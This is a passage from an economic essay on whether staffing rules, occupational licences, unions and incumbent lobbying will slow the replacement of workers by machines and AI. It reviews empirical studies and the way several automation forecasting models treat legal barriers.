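New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 until 2023, with some exceptions for rural areas in its later years. These laws kept attendants at the pumps long after customers elsewhere were filling their own tanks.

In 2000 the economists Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo compared New Jersey and Oregon, which banned self-service gasoline, with the rest of the country. They estimated that the bans added a few cents to the price of a gallon. Because the comparison included only two states with bans, something else about New Jersey or Oregon could explain part of the difference. If the true figure were four cents, a station selling 1.2 million gallons a year would collect an extra $48,000, enough to pay one and a half attendants $32,000 each. In return, drivers don't have to pump their own gas, which especially helps those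 who are disabled or dislike standing in the rain.

A ban on self-service protects only some attendants' jobs. Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek used census records from 1977 to 1992, when self-service was spreading, and found that self-service stations had about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar full-service ones. Self-service stations still needed someone to take payment. A ban in those years would therefore have preserved roughly one attendant's job in four. It may preserve a larger share now that customers can pay by card at the pump.

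In its more populous counties, Oregon replaced its ban on self-service gas with a smaller staffing rule. A station there may offer self-service at no more than half of its pumps and must charge the same price for self-service and full service. The equal price stops the station from passing the savings only to customers who pump their own gas.

Some of the best evidence on licences comes from American states that changed what nurse practitioners may do. These nurses have advanced training and can treat many common conditions, and some states let them prescribe without a doctor's supervision. Morris Kleiner and three co-authors found in 2016 that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child health check by 3% to 16%. They found no sign that the rules affected infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Because states changed their rules at different times, the researchers could follow the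 same state before and after, which comes closer to isolating the effect than comparing strict states with lenient ones.

Chiara Farronato and colleagues had to rely more on differences between states and occupations when they studied an online market for home repairs and improvements. Where licensing was stricter, customers received fewer competing offers and paid higher prices, but were no more satisfied. They also cared much more about reviews and prices than about whether a tradesperson had a licence. Customers' opinions are a fair test of painting, but a poor test of electrical work, because customers may not discover faulty wiring inside a wall for years.

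These studies are better designed than the estimates of what New York could save on subway conductors, which multiply a payroll by the share of jobs that might be cut. But the nurse practitioner studies compare one kind of worker with another, so they don't yet show what would happen to prices if the alternative to a doctor were software.

### Unions and robots

When a union raises wages, buying a machine becomes more attractive to the employer. But if the union can also demand a share of whatever the machine earns, the employer may prefer not to buy it.

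*Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) used data from 53 countries between 1993 and 2013 and found more investment in robots where labour laws and unions were stronger. The pattern was clearest in industries such as car making, where a factory is worth little if workers refuse to run it. Presidente argues that employers buy robots partly to depend less on workers who could strike, but acknowledges that national data cannot establish this. Countries with strong unions may also have more factories of the kind that suit robots.

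*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) covers more than 20,000 workplaces in Europe. Those with a union, works council or similar body were more likely to use robots and advanced digital tools. The difference was small once size, industry and country were taken into account. An earlier version of the paper, *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020), reports a difference of 1.4 percentage points for robots.

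To get closer to cause and effect, the 2023 study compared Italian firms just above and just below 15 workers, the size above which the law gives employees the right to form a representative body. These firms should otherwise be alike. Representation had no clear effect on purchases of robots, but it raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points. The results changed somewhat with the method. Other Italian employment rules also start at that size, though the researchers tried to account for them. By contrast, a German study cited by Belloc and colleagues found that works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants where many people did physically demanding work.

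American evidence is less favourable to unions. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* compares companies where a vote to form a union narrowly passed with companies where it narrowly failed. Luck plays a large part in such close votes, so the comparison isolates the union's effect well. Three years later, the companies where the union won were producing 8.7% fewer patents. But patents measure invention, and a company that stops inventing machines can still buy them. *Unions, innovation, and technology adoption*, which pools results from several countries, also finds that unions reduce investment in innovation, though by less in recent studies than in older ones.

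This evidence doesn't show what a particular clause does. A dockworkers' contract that bans remote cranes and an Italian committee that helps arrange training both count as worker representation, although the contract forbids a machine and the committee may make one easier to introduce. The European results are good evidence against the idea that unions usually block new technology, but they don't show that a rule requiring two people on a train has no effect.

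Union protection for existing workers may also mean fewer jobs for young and less skilled people. *Unions and Automation Risk*, a study of individual workplaces, found that automation could increase the hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but not where there was a union. *Robots and Unions* (2022) found that stronger unions were correlated with a larger fall in industrial jobs for young and less educated people across 28 democracies between 1998 and 2019, though this does not show that unions caused the larger fall. Both findings are consistent with unions putting their current members first.

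### Lobbying against a new technology

Owners of an old technology may resist a new one even more effectively than workers can. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2005) tested whether such resistance slows adoption, using records of 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over about two centuries.

The study had no direct measure of lobbying, so it looked for lobbying's effect on how quickly inventions spread. Some inventions were so much better than what came before that nobody could hold them back. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so couriers could not compete. The telephone was a much smaller advance on the telegraph, so telegraph interests still had a business worth defending. If lobbying matters, the telephone should have spread more slowly where governments were easy to lobby, but the telegraph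 should not have.

The data fit this prediction. Technologies with a close rival spread more slowly under military governments and in less democratic countries, relative to technologies without one. By the paper's estimate, the effect amounts to about half of the variation in how far technologies with a close rival had spread, after allowing for the technology and the date. In Japan, one of the paper's examples, the spread of telephones had caught up with France's before the military took power in the early 1930s. It then fell behind again and did not close the gap until 1960, though the war must explain some of the delay.

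Omitted causes are less of a problem in this design than in a simple comparison of countries, because a poor or badly governed country should be slow to adopt inventions both with and without a close rival. The weak point is that sorting inventions into these two groups took a good deal of judgement. The result for the quality of a country's courts also disappeared in some of the checks. Most of the lobbying that Comin and Hobijn describe came from companies, not from workers or professions.

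Still, the study suggests that a rule is likely to hold when a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person, because the machine's supporters have little to gain and the people it threatens have a great deal to lose. If the machine becomes many times better, customers and employers have far more reason to fight the rule. In all the cases that Comin and Hobijn studied, barriers delayed a technology but did not stop it permanently.

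### What the rules protect

Staffing rules can save lives. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios on certain hospital wards. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared 27 hospitals subject to the rule with 28 that were not, before the change and two years later. The hospitals under the rule had fewer deaths and readmissions than the trend elsewhere would have predicted, and shorter stays. The savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. The hospitals were not chosen at random, but this evidence is much stronger than any produced for requiring a second crew member on freight trains.

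Similar evidence supports licensing. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times in the early twentieth century, and Mark Anderson and colleagues found that maternal deaths fell by several per cent in the places that did so. Childbirth was then very dangerous and many midwives had no training, so licensing could do a lot of good. It can do much less in occupations where mistakes are rare or minor.

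Both examples concern how many people do a job, or how well trained they are. They show that not every required worker is a waste, but they don't show that a person does the job better than a machine.

Rules also protect workers' incomes, and economists have measured well how much workers lose when they are laid off. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed American men who had been with their employer for at least three years and lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the rest of their careers, these men lost 1.4 years' worth of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. Most found other work, but at lower pay. Daniel Sullivan and von Wachter found that death rates among such workers rose sharply in the years after the layoff.

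Those layoffs had many causes. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied job losses that were clearly due to automation, when American cities switched to mechanical telephone exchanges. A decade later, women who had been operators were less likely to be working, and those who had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid ones. Young women who would once have become operators did about as well as before, because there were more jobs in other occupations.

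These losses can be compared with the savings from a machine. In the earlier example, the worker earns $100,000 a year and the machine would save the employer $60,000 a year. Losing 1.4 years' earnings would cost the worker $140,000, which the savings would cover in a little over two years. In a recession the worker would lose $280,000, which the savings would take almost five years to cover. If the old wage was high because the union could shut a port, part of the worker's loss may be a gain to somebody else.

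On these figures, lost income is a good reason to delay introducing a machine until the labour market is strong, or to make the employer compensate the people the machine replaces. It is a weak reason to keep the post permanently, because the next person to fill it does not yet depend on it, so a permanent rule needs another justification, such as safety.

### How many workers the rules cover

Nobody counts the jobs that exist because of a rule. The closest official figures are for people who hold a licence or are represented by a union.

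| Group | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Americans with an occupational licence | Just over a fifth |
| Americans who belong to a union (2024) | 9.9% |
| Americans covered by a union contract (2024) | 11.1% |
| Private-sector Americans who belong to a union (2024) | 5.9% |
| Workers in the European Union with a licence | About 22% |
| Workers covered by collective agreements in France, Italy and Spain | Almost all |

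The American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The European licensing figure comes from a survey that Maria Koumenta and Mario Pagliero analysed in 2019, and the European figure for collective agreements comes from Presidente. Europe and the United States are much alike in licensing but very different in bargaining. But an Italian shop assistant may work under a national agreement that sets minimum pay and has nothing to do with machines, so almost complete coverage does not mean that almost every job is safe.

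At most about a third of American workers have a licence or a union contract. The true share is lower, because this figure counts people with both twice, including many nurses and teachers.

Even that figure greatly overstates how many jobs the rules protect now. Plumbers and hairdressers need licences in many places, but no machine is about to replace them, so the licences are not currently protecting their jobs from automation. Many licences let one person approve a growing amount of work, and most union contracts do not fix the number of people on each machine. Suppose rules cover 33 in every 100 workers, an employer could profitably replace 7 of those 33 with machines, and the rules would prevent it for 4 of the 7. The rules would then protect 4 jobs in 100.

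The same third also leaves out some people whose jobs these rules protect. A billing code that pays only for a doctor's reading protects a job, as does an insurer's refusal to cover unsupervised software, but neither appears in any count of licences. A secretary in a law firm has no licence, but may owe the job to a rule that keeps the lawyer in business.

As machines improve, the rules can also protect more jobs without any change in the law, because a licence that makes no difference today may be all that keeps someone in work in ten years. Suppose employers could profitably replace 20 of the 33 covered workers instead of 7. If the rules still prevented the same proportion of replacements, they would protect about 11 jobs in 100.

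### Will the rules hold back AI?

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (2023) that AI was in effect already illegal in most of the economy. He pointed out that prices had fallen for lightly regulated goods such as televisions and software, but had risen in health care, education and housing, where governments control much of what anyone may sell. As the lightly regulated goods get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money in the regulated sectors, and technology affects less of the economy.

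Protected services can take up a larger share of a household's spending without getting more expensive. For example, a household might spend $20 on protected services and $80 on everything else. If machines cut the price of everything else by 90% and the household buys the same things as before, it will spend $20 on protected services and $8 on the rest. The share spent on protected services will have risen from 20% to 71%.

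Regulation in these industries usually reserves certain acts for certain people and leaves the rest of the work, which can be a large share of the payroll, open to machines. Even Illinois, which bans AI therapists, lets therapists use software for paperwork.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar forecast by a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, because organisations and institutions change slowly and people are rightly cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They treat law as only one of the things that slow its spread. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems.

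That may be right about the kind of work people will do, but it is little help in predicting how many people will do it. In the loan example, ten reviewers could control as many decisions as 200 had before. Control would employ a large share of today's workers only if the number of decisions grew enormously or something stopped each person from supervising more of them.

Competition may weaken these protections. The iron miners' rules looked permanent for as long as distance kept Brazilian ore out of Chicago. Much of the work that AI can do costs nothing to ship, so a foreign company with no union or licence may be able to sell it to the same customers. People can also bypass the rules, as when a tenant asks a chatbot about an eviction notice instead of paying a lawyer. And as protected services take up more of what households spend, voters and employers have more to gain from changing the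 law.

These protections can cover fewer workers even if nobody repeals a rule or gives up a contract clause. Massimo Anelli and co-authors studied 15 countries in western Europe between 2002 and 2018 and found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. Jobs moved to industries where fewer people had ever belonged to a union, and there was no clear sign that workers within the affected industries left theirs.

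Competition threatens some of these rules far more than others. A union contract at one company is at risk as soon as a rival can do the work without it, while a licensing law or a subway's crew rule can last until politicians decide to change it. Andreessen's forecast therefore looks most plausible for hospitals, schools and courts, and least plausible for office work that customers can buy from anywhere. Because that office work includes a great many jobs that AI can already do, regulation and unions seem unlikely to protect most of the economy, though they may well protect some large occupations for a long time.

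### How economic models treat the rules

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how investment in AI might affect economic growth. It assumes that as developers use more computing power, AI can take over more kinds of work, starting with the simplest. Growth in the model can still slow, for example when other production depends on work that AI cannot yet do. But the model includes no laws that prevent AI from doing tasks it is able to do. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation and hopes that future versions will include regulations that restrict the automation of occupations such as lawyers and judges.

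Leaving the rules out makes the results easier to interpret, as long as readers understand that they show what AI could do to an economy if rules didn't hold it back. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, two researchers who have worked with Epoch AI, had earlier named the strength of the regulatory response as one of the main uncertainties about whether AI would cause explosive growth.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, try to account for the obstacles to automation. They split 923 American occupations into 2,087 activities and had four language models rate each activity on two scales. The first, from 0 to 3, measures how well AI could do the activity alone. The second, from 1 to 5, measures how bad a failure would be, where 4 means a severe risk of a lawsuit and 5 means injury or death. A formula combines the two ratings into a score from 0, for no automation, to 1.

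| How well AI can do it | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 (lawsuit) | Risk 5 (injury or death) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (best) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this method, only 41 of the 923 occupations score 0.6 or more, and more than half score below 0.3. Data scientists score highest, at about 0.71. The scores depend on the numbers in the table, which are assumptions, so they do not show that risk protects most jobs. Gao and Huang chose the numbers as rough values and suggest that later researchers replace them with evidence from insurance settlements.

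The researchers asked 31 experts to rate 100 of the activities and compared their answers with those of the language models. The experts and models agreed closely about what AI can do, with a correlation of 0.83 or 0.88 (the paper gives both), but much less about risk, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.6. On the activities that had divided the language models most, experts in law and management rated the risk about a third of a point higher on the five-point scale. These ratings are evidence about how managers think, but the paper contains no data on whether any employer adopted or rejected AI because of a rule.

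The risk rating also doesn't record whether a rule exists. Dishwashers score 0, the same as oral surgeons, although no law reserves dishwashing for qualified people. A train conductor would get the same score in a state with a crew law as in one without.

The paper tests its assumptions by trying a more permissive formula and a stricter one. The ranking of occupations hardly changes, but the score for an activity that AI does very well and that carries a risk of lawsuits rises from 0 under the strict formula to 0.7 under the permissive one. The test therefore gives some support to the ranking of jobs by exposure, but it does not help estimate how many jobs will be lost.

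The scores can also understate how much work AI could do, because a task gets the score of its least automatable step. If AI can do four steps out of five and the last one is dangerous, the whole task scores 0. A person still has to stay involved, but if the steps take equal time, that person works only a fifth as long on each case, and the employer may need only a fifth as many people.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) gives legal obstacles much less weight. Its model of 236 occupations cuts a task's score by 30% when the task's description contains words such as "certify", "prescribe" or "diagnose". The cut also applies to sorting patients into "diagnosis-related groups", which means classifying hospital stays, not diagnosing patients. Gupta and Kumar project that 93% of the occupations will face at least a moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by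 2030. The model places judges among the most exposed, although few jobs have stronger legal protection.

For a task that AI could do perfectly but that might end in a lawsuit, one model cuts the score by 70% and the other by 30%. Neither figure is backed by evidence, and much of the difference between the models' forecasts comes from choices like this one.

Using a single penalty for sign-off rules and minimum crew rules would be a mistake, even if someone could measure it, because the two kinds of rule preserve very different numbers of jobs. Gupta and Kumar describe an office where one person checks the work of fifty AI bookkeepers. If each AI bookkeeper replaces one human, a sign-off rule at that ratio would leave 2 jobs out of 100, while a rule requiring one person for each AI bookkeeper would leave all 100.
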